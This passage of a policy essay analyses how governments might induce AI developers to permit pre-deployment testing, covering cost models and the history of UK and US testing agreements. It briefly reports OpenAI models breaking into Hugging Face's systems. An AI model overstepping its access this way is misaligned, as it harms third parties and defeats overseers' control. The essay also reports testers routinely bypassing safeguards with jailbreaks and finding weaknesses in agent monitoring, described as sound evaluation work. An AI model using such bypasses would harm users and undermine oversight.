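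A shared test format would set out how testers connect to a model, how the model uses software tools and how testers record the results. It would spare testers the kind of reprogramming that OpenAI's o1 required. A company that had already adapted its systems to the format would also have a reason to prefer it to one that a new agency might create.

A standing connection would let testers reach unreleased models on the company's own servers, with a guarantee that the company does not log their queries. The company would no longer have to arrange access for each new model. To refuse access, someone at the company would have to make a decision and explain it, whereas now a busy company can refuse just by being slow to reply.

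Lawrence similarly interprets the reactors promised to North Korea in the Agreed Framework of 1994 as an attempt to build a normal relationship in physical form, one that would "hardwire us all in", more than as a bribe. A secure connection could tie a company and a government together because both would have spent money on something useful only while they cooperate. The tie would be much weaker than the one a power station creates, since the company could switch the connection off in a minute. Nobody finished the North Korean reactors, so that case shows only why shared infrastructure might help.

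Scheduling tests in every release plan is the first expensive step, because a delay of even a few weeks can drive customers away. In return, the government would have to promise that a company reserving the 20 business days suggested in the European Union's code of practice would get its results within that time. If the government preferred to buy tested models, the company's sales staff would have a reason to protect the testing time. After several releases, managers might treat the tests like other quality checks and find a proposal to skip them unusual.

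Reduced-safeguard models come last because they carry the most risk for the company. Anyone who stole one could use it without its refusals and filters. By this stage, though, the company would have a secure way to provide the model and some experience of how testers handle what they learn. Once providing these models is the default, the company must explain why a particular model should be an exception, rather than testers having to explain why they need the protections removed.

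A company could also take the first two steps, collect the briefings and publicity, and then stop. To discourage this, the government could make the early rewards temporary and tie the larger ones to completed tests. It could then let a reward such as the purchasing preference expire and see whether the company still includes testing in its next release plan. If it does, the incentives have probably changed how the company works.

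### Evidence from other industries

Arbel relies on two American programmes to show that recognition works. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987, honours well-run organisations and carries no cash prize. Arbel cites an estimate that its benefits outweigh its costs by about 820 to 1, and NIST's *Baldrige Program Impacts* still displays the figure.

The number comes from Link and Scott (2011), *Economic Evaluation of the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program*. The programme's own office surveyed 273 recent applicants, and 45 replied. Respondents were asked to imagine that the Baldrige criteria, a published guide to good management, had never existed. They then estimated what it would have cost to reach the same level of expertise by other means, and how far their quality and sales would still have fallen short.

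The result depends a lot on which benefits are counted. When Link and Scott counted only the money applicants saved by not developing their own methods, the ratio was 3 to 1. Adding the gains to customers raised it to 107 to 1, and also adding the gains to the organisations raised it to 820 to 1. These figures extend the survey answers to all 273 applicants. For the 45 that replied, the ratio with all these benefits included was 351 to 1. The journal version, *On the social value of quality* (Link and Scott, 2012), gives the result as a range between 351 to 1 and 820 to 1.

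Even the lowest ratio depends on managers' guesses about a hypothetical scenario, and the managers who answered may have liked the programme more than those who ignored the survey. The study also did not compare applicants with similar organisations that had chosen not to apply. More importantly for Arbel's argument, the questions were mostly about the value of the criteria and did not separate the effect of the prize from that of a free and useful guide. The study therefore supports the shared test format more strongly than it supports a presidential medal.

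The other programme is the Voluntary Protection Programs of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. Members may fly a flag at the worksite, and OSHA lists them on its website. Besides this recognition, they are exempt from OSHA's programmed inspections, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA’s VPP controls are insufficient*. Arbel reports that their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages.

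The 50% figure does not show that joining the programme prevents injuries. OSHA aims for member sites to have injury rates 50% below average, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Voluntary Workplace Safety Program Needs Oversight, Says Study* (2009). If an industry averages four injuries per 100 workers and a programme admits only sites with two or fewer, its members will be at least 50% below average on the day they join. To measure the programme's effect, a researcher would need to follow the same sites before and after joining and compare them with similar sites that stayed out.

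OSHA commissioned a study of the programme's effectiveness, but *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found the study unreliable because of its design and low response rates. According to Safety+Health's *GAO report prompts OSHA to evaluate its Voluntary Protection Programs*, OSHA defended the 50% comparison as a good measure, but the auditors doubted it because of discrepancies in the injury rates.

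They had also found that 12% of member sites had injury or illness rates above their industry's average, and that one site had stayed in the programme after three deaths in five years. A later audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2014) compared a sample of reported injury rates with the original records and found that the two differed by more than half in 60% of cases. The auditors picked this sample by judgement, so the true share across the programme could be much lower. Still, OSHA was excusing sites from inspections partly on the basis of injury rates it had not checked well.

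Arbel draws evidence on culture from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The institute sends experienced engineers to inspect members' plants and lets chief executives see how their plants compare with others. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees credits it with large improvements in safety. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

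Arbel uses the institute to argue that a safety culture can come before regulation. The institute did set some norms before regulators did, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed every plant and could shut one down. Rees thought the institute's influence depended partly on that power. Most electricity companies at the time also had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers might also fear an accident at another company, but they compete for the same customers, and the US government has no comparable licence to withdraw.

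Chemical companies tried something similar with less success. Their trade association started Responsible Care in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster in India, and members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in 2000 and found that members were cutting pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At that time, the programme had no outside inspections and did not expel members for poor performance. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others in their part of the industry, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better image. Voluntary programmes can therefore attract poor performers as well as good ones.

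In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency launched its 33/50 programme, asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. They reached the 50% target a year early, but the agency measured the cuts from 1988, so some of them predated the programme. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna concluded in 2007 that the later cuts might also have reflected an existing trend.

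These cases support inspection more than recognition. The nuclear institute checked its members' work in person and had a powerful regulator behind it. Early Responsible Care relied on promises, and OSHA relied partly on unreliable reports. The cases differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it is a good reason to reward a company for tests that officials have run.

Self-selection would be a serious problem in AI too. The first companies to accept rewards for testing would probably be those that already work well with governments, and officials could easily credit the rewards for cooperation that began before them. Officials could learn more by offering a reward to different companies at different times and checking whether each company changed its behaviour after its offer. Even this would give rough results, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

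### Rewards for appearances

Arbel accepts that companies might relabel ordinary research as safety research to collect a tax credit. This would be easy, because scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, whether or not anyone has worked on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan includes audits to catch this. Arbel adds that it would be irrational for such rich companies to devise elaborate schemes to misuse a modest subsidy, especially given the damage to their reputations.

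This reply is only partly convincing. A company could describe a project generously on a tax form without an elaborate scheme, as many do with ordinary research credits. The argument also weakens the case for the proposal, because a subsidy too small to be worth misusing may also be too small to change where a company puts its engineers. Arbel would answer that safety budgets are so low that even a small amount could make a difference. That is plausible for the research itself, but less so for a decision to delay a profitable release.

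Arbel is more confident about prestige, arguing that a company cannot consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a public ranking. That may be true of a ranking based on hard problems that independent judges have checked, but sites could keep OSHA's flag despite poor safety records. A medal for "cooperation with government testing" would be especially easy to win with little real cooperation. A company could provide a heavily filtered model for three days, take part in the ceremony and keep its more capable model for internal use.

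The reward should therefore depend on details that testers can confirm, such as how long they had, which safeguards the company removed and whether the version they tested matched the one released. Testers would also need to be free to report poor access. Doing so could be awkward for a small institute that needs the company's goodwill to test its next model, so a separate office might have to decide who gets the reward.

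Appearances can also affect later laws. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argues that technologies presented as improving safety can serve to avoid regulation. It draws on Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks, which distinguished designs that help a company escape existing rules from those that help it secure more favourable rules later. A government badge, though not a technology, could have the second effect. Arbel says catalytic measures "foreclose nothing" and could prepare the way for mandates, but a company with a presidential medal for safety would have a strong argument against making testing compulsory.

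## How a company's incentives differ from a state's

Nincic developed the exchange and catalytic models to explain how to deal with hostile governments. An AI developer answers to customers, investors and courts, and it can lose business to a rival within days. Both models can still apply to a developer, but some of their conditions are easier to meet than with states and others are harder.

### What a developer gains and risks

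For a company, the largest cost of testing before release is usually the delay. A new model earns nothing until it goes on sale, and a delay saves the company little because much of its spending continues. Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Still, a day's delay costs much less than a day's revenue, since customers keep paying for the older models. Tests cause no delay if they run alongside other work that the company has to finish before the release.

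Testing also takes up engineers' time. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and suggests that contract templates and a dedicated liaison could reduce the burden.

A leak is unlikely but could harm a company far more than a delay. Testers may see how the safety filters work, and Charnock and colleagues noted in their January paper that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Anthropic has warned investors that states might break into its systems and that people might take jobs there under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Giving government testers access creates another way into a company's systems. Companies can reduce the risk by giving testers temporary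 accounts and only the information they need.

A company also risks having the testers find something bad. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) studied a related arrangement in which developers report safety information to governments. They expected companies to worry about their reputations and about lawsuits, and noted that a duty to disclose test results might discourage rigorous testing. Government tests create a similar problem, because a company that releases a model after officials have warned it of a flaw will struggle to convince a court that it did not know.

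Kolt and colleagues suggest a "safe harbour", a law protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in testing. Such a law would remove one reason to refuse tests if it stopped victims from using the testers' report in court, but if it excused the flaw itself, it would also remove a reason to fix it.

In return, the developer gets free expertise, including some that it cannot hire. One person from METR, the non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 and found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. Government specialists could be similarly useful in areas where they have secret information. Good access can also protect a company from false alarms, because testers with more time and context are less likely to overstate a danger. Finding a serious flaw early is especially valuable when the company cannot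 insure against the consequences. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Cooperation can also improve a developer's reputation with customers and officials. It may give the developer some influence over future rules, and a company that helps design the first tests will probably find later standards easier to meet.

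Charnock and colleagues argued in January that, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. This volunteering is reasonable evidence about the access companies already give, but weaker evidence about the longer and deeper access they have so far withheld, which may have greater drawbacks.

### What a government gains and risks

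Test results help officials protect the public, get early warning of threats, and write rules that fit the technology. Kolt and colleagues note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address general-purpose models. An intelligence agency may have a further interest in a model that finds software weaknesses, because the agency could use that ability itself.

But governments want their own AI industry to succeed. A three-day delay at an American company helps a Chinese competitor that does not wait. The public may also blame officials if a model they tested later causes harm. A ministry that promotes AI therefore has reasons to prefer short tests and results that attract little attention, even if it wants models to be safe.

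The same government may also be the developer's customer and regulator. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the threat of losing them gives the government little direct influence. But the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the company along with others in the industry. Anthropic has warned that official disapproval could also put off commercial customers. SpaceX, by contrast, told its investors that good relations with US agencies were critical to its business. A government's purchases may therefore give it much more influence over one developer than another.

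These overlapping roles make it harder for a company to trust the testers. Drezner observes that states resist concessions that an opponent could use against them later. For example, a country that grants another state a military base may be threatened from that base in their next dispute. A developer might similarly fear that revealing a weakness to testers will lead to a sales ban later.

One remedy is to let a company share sensitive findings with some parts of government but not others, as Kolt and colleagues propose for reporting. A company would trust the testers more if the law kept their findings from its regulator, but the regulator might then not learn about a model that was too dangerous to sell. A workable rule would need an exception for serious danger, and companies would worry about how officials interpreted it.

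### How companies differ from the states in the theory

Some of the governments Nincic studied drew support from conflict with foreigners, partly from smugglers who profited from sanctions. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's relatives ran the smuggling and shared the profits with politically important groups. An AI company has no such group, because nobody there owes their job to bad relations with government testers. This makes the exchange model easier to apply to a company, since the government has to cover the commercial cost of testing but does not have to compensate anyone for losing the benefits of conflict.

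These differences have a more mixed effect on the catalytic model. In that model, benefits could change a state's interests partly by weakening the people who profited from hostility. At an AI company, the people most likely to resist testing are managers who want to release on time, and friendlier relations with the government do not weaken them. They will change their minds only if testing becomes quick or starts to help them sell the product.

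Nincic also found that inducements work best when a government's hold on power is insecure and it needs new supporters. A company may be in a similar position after an accident or before a sale of shares, when it badly needs outsiders' trust. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised independent evaluators access like an employee's. The timing fits Nincic's account, but OpenAI had worked with outside testers before the incident, so the case is only suggestive.

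Drezner expects few inducements between states, mainly because no court can enforce the bargain. In a working legal system, contracts can deal with delayed payment and actions that one side cannot observe. A government and a developer could sign a contract that named the models, the dates and the penalties. This would make it much easier to meet the exchange model's condition that both sides feel secure. It would not fully solve the problem of hidden models, because a government can only sue over a breach it discovers.

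The law protects companies less well when the government breaks an informal understanding or changes the rules. Anthropic went to court after the US Department of War labelled it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August 2026, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Unlike Libya, which had no court able to enforce its bargain, a company can go to court, but it can lose many customers while it waits months for a ruling.

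AI developers sell similar products to many of the same customers, so a developer that admits inspectors may quickly lose customers to a rival. States have rivals too, but admitting inspectors does not make their citizens leave for a neighbouring country. Stix and colleagues describe a possible "winner takes all" race, because a company with the best AI can use it to build the next generation faster. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI in this way.

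Competition increases what a government must offer in an exchange, and it can undo a catalytic change after the government has provided incentives for it. When Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy in February 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Even so, thezvi reports that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators unilaterally, while insisting that other measures to slow AI development must cover the whole industry. Giving evaluators access may burden a company so little that it will do so without requiring the same of its competitors.

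Developers also have a reason to want their rivals tested. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer might therefore support a testing requirement that applies to every company, even if it would refuse to adopt the same requirement alone.

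**Investors.** A company's owners can sell their shares as soon as they think it is falling behind. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might decide that Anthropic was "slow and too safe". Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow down Anthropic's products. Under this pressure, managers can defend a delay more easily if they can show shareholders what the company received in exchange. A gradual change in how the company works is harder to defend because it has no such obvious benefit.

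A company's legal structure can reduce this pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with its public purpose. That gives its directors some freedom to accept tests that cost money, though it does not require them to. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of this freedom.

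The states in Nincic's cases often needed money, fuel or trade, whereas Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. A payment can still cover such a company's testing costs, but it will not make the company dependent in the way that oil deliveries can make a poor country dependent. Catalytic incentives therefore have to offer something other than money, or change what testing costs.

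A company's engineers can leave for a rival much more easily than a state's officials or soldiers can change countries. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of annual revenue per employee, so it has good reason to keep them happy. Employees can also embarrass the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly backed a critic who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep pushing ahead, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

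Such people could be the inside supporters that the catalytic model needs. They have influence because they can leave, but when they do, the company loses the people who would have defended the tests. Most reformers in Iran, by contrast, had to stay in the country.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A government wants to test a new model before its release. The tests would delay the release by three days, at a cost to the developer of $20 million a day, and would add a 0.1% chance of a leak that would cost it $5 billion. The developer's expected cost is:

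3 × $20 million + 0.1% × $5 billion = $60 million + $5 million = $65 million

Testing leaves the developer $50 million worse off, even after counting the $15 million it gains from the findings and the good publicity. Under the exchange model, the government must therefore pay it at least $50 million for every release.

The government could instead spend $80 million once on a testing pipeline, with a secure connection, a shared test format and trained staff. Suppose the pipeline shortens the delay to half a day, which would still cost the developer $10 million, and lowers the leak risk to 0.04%, an expected cost of $2 million. Each test would then cost the developer $12 million and still be worth $15 million to it, so the developer would gain $3 million per test and continue without payment.

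The pipeline costs the government $80 million whether it is used for one release or two. An exchange costs $50 million per release, so the pipeline is cheaper after two releases. However, the pipeline takes time to build. If the developer releases two models before it is finished, the government must either leave them untested or spend another $100 million on exchanges.

If a rival skips testing and takes $5 million of the developer's business at each release, testing through the pipeline costs the developer $17 million. That is $2 million more than it is worth, so the developer stops taking part.

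The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Lowest payment per release without the pipeline | Developer's result per release with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | Gains $3 million |
| Tests cause no delay | None needed | Gains $13 million |
| Pipeline leaves the leak risk at 0.1% | $50 million | Breaks even |
| Findings and publicity are worth $10 million | $55 million | Loses $2 million |
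| A day's delay costs $88 million | $254 million | Loses $31 million |
| A rival takes $5 million of business | $55 million | Loses $2 million |

The length of the delay matters most. Even without the pipeline, the developer would accept unpaid tests if they held up the release by half a day or less. A government should therefore first try to start its tests earlier, which might cost far less than $80 million.

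Asking before the company announces a release date may also help. Nincic draws on prospect theory, which holds that people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Managers who have promised customers a date may see a three-day postponement as a loss, but they might hardly notice the three days if the plan had included them from the start.

A cost of $20 million a day is reasonable, since it is roughly 11% of Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. That revenue had grown by 45% in three months. If the cost of delay grew at the same rate for a year, it would reach about $88 million a day, the figure in the table. The pipeline would then no longer be enough unless the value of the findings had also grown, which it probably would have somewhat, because a flaw would affect more customers.

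The cost of a leak is harder to estimate because nobody has good data on how often government testers leak models. Multiplying the loss by its probability also assumes that the developer cares only about the average. A cautious board might give up much more than $5 million to avoid a small chance of losing $5 billion. The pipeline could also raise the risk of a leak if a permanent connection gave attackers more time to find a way in. At a leak risk of 0.2%, the developer would lose $5 million on each test through the pipeline.

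The findings may become less valuable to the company over time. The first tests might reveal obvious weaknesses that the company then learns to catch itself, and private evaluators may offer similar help. The company gains only $3 million a release from the pipeline, so a modest fall in the findings' value would be enough to end its cooperation.

The comparison of costs also assumes that the pipeline works for later models. If each new model needed its own $80 million pipeline, paying $50 million for access would be cheaper. Neither would be easy for the existing institutes to afford. A single $50 million payment is five times the US testing centre's annual budget, and the pipeline would cost about as much as UK AISI spends in a year.

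### Exchange and catalytic incentives compared

An exchange is faster than a catalytic programme because the government can test the next model once both sides have signed. It is therefore better suited to a dangerous model that is weeks from release. A catalytic programme needs time to build equipment and several releases to form habits. This is a serious weakness in AI, where Anthropic warns that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly. A government can reduce the problem by buying access while it builds the catalytic programme, but it must then pay for both.

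The pipeline is better value if the developer releases many models and keeps cooperating. The exchange is safer for a government that doubts either condition. An offer that the company refuses costs the government little, but it spends the $80 million for the pipeline whether or not the developer ever lets testers use it. Starting with one team and one type of test would limit the loss.

Catalytic incentives, which encourage a company to make testing a habit, are supposed to last longer than an exchange of access for payment, but this depends on what changes. If a legislature cuts the testing budget, an exchange ends with the payments, while a company that finds tests useful may carry on. If a new rival appears, the exchange may last longer, because a two-year contract, unlike a habit, still binds a company that has come to regret it. It would be sensible to put the main terms in a contract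 even when the company seems keen, so that a bad quarter does not end the arrangement.

Both methods initially depend on particular people. After Anthropic's share sale, a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so persuading a few people could be enough to secure access. Their support could also disappear quickly. An independent trust will elect most of the board, which might keep a policy going after the founders leave, but only if the trustees value it.

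A contract makes access for testing depend less on who runs the company, because it also binds whoever runs it next. Catalytic incentives reduce this dependence more slowly, as testing becomes part of more people's jobs, and until then they may rely on one enthusiastic manager. Governments have the same weakness, since a new minister can lose interest in a programme that needed five years to work.

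Competition from rivals can undermine both methods, but under a contract the government can see the problem, because the developer asks for another $5 million and the government decides whether to pay. Under a catalytic programme, the company may instead give testers less time or an older model. In the example, paying $2 million per release would be enough to keep the developer using the pipeline. The pipeline would still save a lot of money, because the government would have to pay $55 million without it.

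A government can also try to change what the rival does. Suppose both developers have a pipeline and face the same costs. If both accept tests, each gains $3 million per release, and if neither does, neither gains anything. If only one does, it loses $2 million and the other gains $5 million from the business it takes. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both accepted them than if neither did.

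Repeated releases give companies a reason to allow tests. A company that skips tests once gains $5 million, but if its rival then skips them too, it gains nothing afterwards. Two releases with tests would have brought it $6 million. Nincic cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that tit-for-tat, in which each side responds in kind to the other's cooperation or refusal, best sustains cooperation between adversaries who expect to keep dealing with each other. Tit-for-tat requires each developer to know whether the other allowed tests, so the government would have to publish that information. It would probably fail if a company believed that its next model could win the race.

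Kolt and colleagues suggest a firmer commitment, in which developers would agree to take part together and pay a deposit that they would get back in stages as long as they cooperated in good faith. In the example, losing slightly more than $2 million of the deposit for each skipped test would make testing the better choice for both companies, whatever the other did. The government would not have to pay either company. However, a developer could still refuse to join, perhaps because it was based abroad, and keep taking $5 million of business from those that joined.

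## Voluntary testing agreements in Britain and the United States, 2023 to May 2026

Britain and the United States got most of their early access to unreleased models by asking companies for it. Between 2023 and May 2026, neither government announced a payment, tax credit or permit in return. Both offered their testers' work and some prestige. At first, the companies promised little that anyone could check.

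### What companies promised in 2023

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK government's account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), describes a discussion of safety and governance. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak also got each of them to agree to let British officials test their latest models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

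Officials had negotiated that wording but had not settled what it meant in practice. They asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, which other governments might then have demanded too. In Nincic's terms, Britain could offer far less than the companies' reservation price, the least they would accept in return for the weights. A chat interface soon proved enough for the tests Britain wanted to run. Officials dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

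The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models and asked about harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to design advanced experiments with a harmless virus could do the same with a dangerous one.

In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they promised to test their systems internally and externally before release, partly through independent experts. A company could keep this promise by hiring a private evaluator, without showing the model to any government. The companies also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities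 with governments and each other.

Even these promises covered few models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July version applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier. A company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would therefore never have had to test anything. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best. It set up no way to monitor compliance.

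Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Its session on testing brought together ten countries, the European Union and most of the leading developers, including xAI. In the chair's statement, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, but no company undertook to give a government a model. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that models developed in their own countries were externally evaluated before and after release. This role was of limited use to Britain, since American companies owned most of the models it wanted to test.

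In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the result in stronger terms than the published statement, calling it a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access". The companies may well have promised more in private than in the published statement. *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed before the summit to giving UK AISI their latest models before release. But an outsider could not have used the Bletchley text to show that any of them had broken a commitment.

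By the end of 2023, Britain had gained mainly working relationships and a reason to build a testing team quickly. The companies had gained a seat beside heads of government while giving up very little, and none of this required them to change how they released models.

### Slow access in Britain

By February 2024, UK AISI was testing unreleased models. Three people with knowledge of the matter later told TIME that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Two of them said the test found no significant risks beyond those already known.

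Other companies were slower to provide access. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not given UK AISI access to their new models before release. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute said this was true of three of the four major developers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement" (quoted in Haven 2024, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*).

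The difficulties were real, although Clark stood to benefit from this explanation. In 2023 nobody had settled the technical terms of access, and UK AISI was still building its tests. Haven, who had worked on governance at a technology company, describes similar problems with the later American agreements. Companies face possible delays and demands on their engineers' time, and they have to connect their systems securely to those of several governments.

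Technical difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Google had already overcome it and Anthropic did so within about two months of Clark's remark. UK AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. Companies faced no penalty for being late, so they may have left a few weeks' work until the next release. This is an inference, because none of them has published an account of its decisions in those months.

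The access governments received could also be limited. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argues that UK AISI had only the shallowest kind of access in June, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Anthropic had techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing, but described them as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The post's argument relies partly on what Anthropic didn't mention, so it is plausible but not certain.

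UK AISI reported "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing after Bletchley. This and Politico's account could both be true if companies were discussing tests they had not yet allowed. The institute had tested 16 models by late 2024, though TIME could name only three frontier models tested before public launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Because Britain relied on the companies' goodwill, officials thought it more important after the argument over weights to stay on good terms with them than to press them and risk losing access. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Irving did not rule out asking for the weights again if the institute needed them.

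### The American memoranda of August 2024

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

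*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) notes that memoranda of this kind are not legally binding. Haven adds that the full texts were not public, and that the announcement named no penalty for a company that ignored the results and did not define which findings would call for action. Still, the memoranda covered future models in general, so the institute would no longer have to start over with each release, and each company's staff could plan around a standing arrangement.

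### The first joint tests

Within three months of signing, Anthropic gave both institutes an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released on 22 October 2024. OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The institutes describe the length of each test only as "a limited period". Both companies received the findings before releasing their models.

The institutes used black-box access for these tests. They first ran a trial set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their set-up that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and software before running the full tests. In the agent tasks, a program sent the model a prompt, turned its reply into a computer command, ran the command in a sealed environment and sent back the result. The program repeated this until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

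NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give the main scores. The second column in each pair shows the best result among the other models the institutes tested for comparison.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
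| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Several of these gaps are too small to mean much. On the American cybersecurity challenges, for instance, Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. Claude's test also somewhat favoured it over other companies' models, because US AISI and UK AISI had deliberately tuned their software to work with Anthropic's models to avoid underestimating the new one. Trouble with software tools may partly explain o1's weak score in software engineering. o1's clearest advance was in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the other models could.

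Claude mostly did worse than human experts on multiple-choice biology research questions, but it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences when it had access to specialist software. The institutes also attacked Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Publicly known jailbreaks worked in most of the American tests, and UK AISI found that it could "routinely" get past the safeguards with a mixture of public and private ones. NIST noted that other developers' models had similar weaknesses. The published o1 tests did not cover safeguards.

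The governments obtained measurements of two important models and some practice at working together, but they did not have enough time to reach firm conclusions. US AISI and UK AISI expected ordinary users to find further ways to improve Claude's performance and bypass its safeguards, because users would have longer to try. The two institutes did not report whether Anthropic had changed the safeguards before the release. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results.

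The tests show that a company could include government testers in its preparations for a release at least once, but not that either company had made this routine.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on whether companies kept their 2023 promises. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company arranged external red-teaming or ran a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. The signatories included Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

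The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, well above the average for those that joined later. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The criterion most relevant to government testing was whether a company shared non-public information with a government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, because of their memoranda with the American institute. Every signatory belonged to a consortium run by the institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give the government private information. Public evidence suggests that the promise to share information with governments produced little until the institute negotiated specific agreements more than a year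 later.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Google failed the question on sharing with governments even though, if TIME's sources are right, it had let UK AISI test Gemini Ultra before launch. The scoring rules excluded press reports. Companies also have a fair security reason to say little about how they protect their weights. The low average therefore does not prove that companies broke half their promises.

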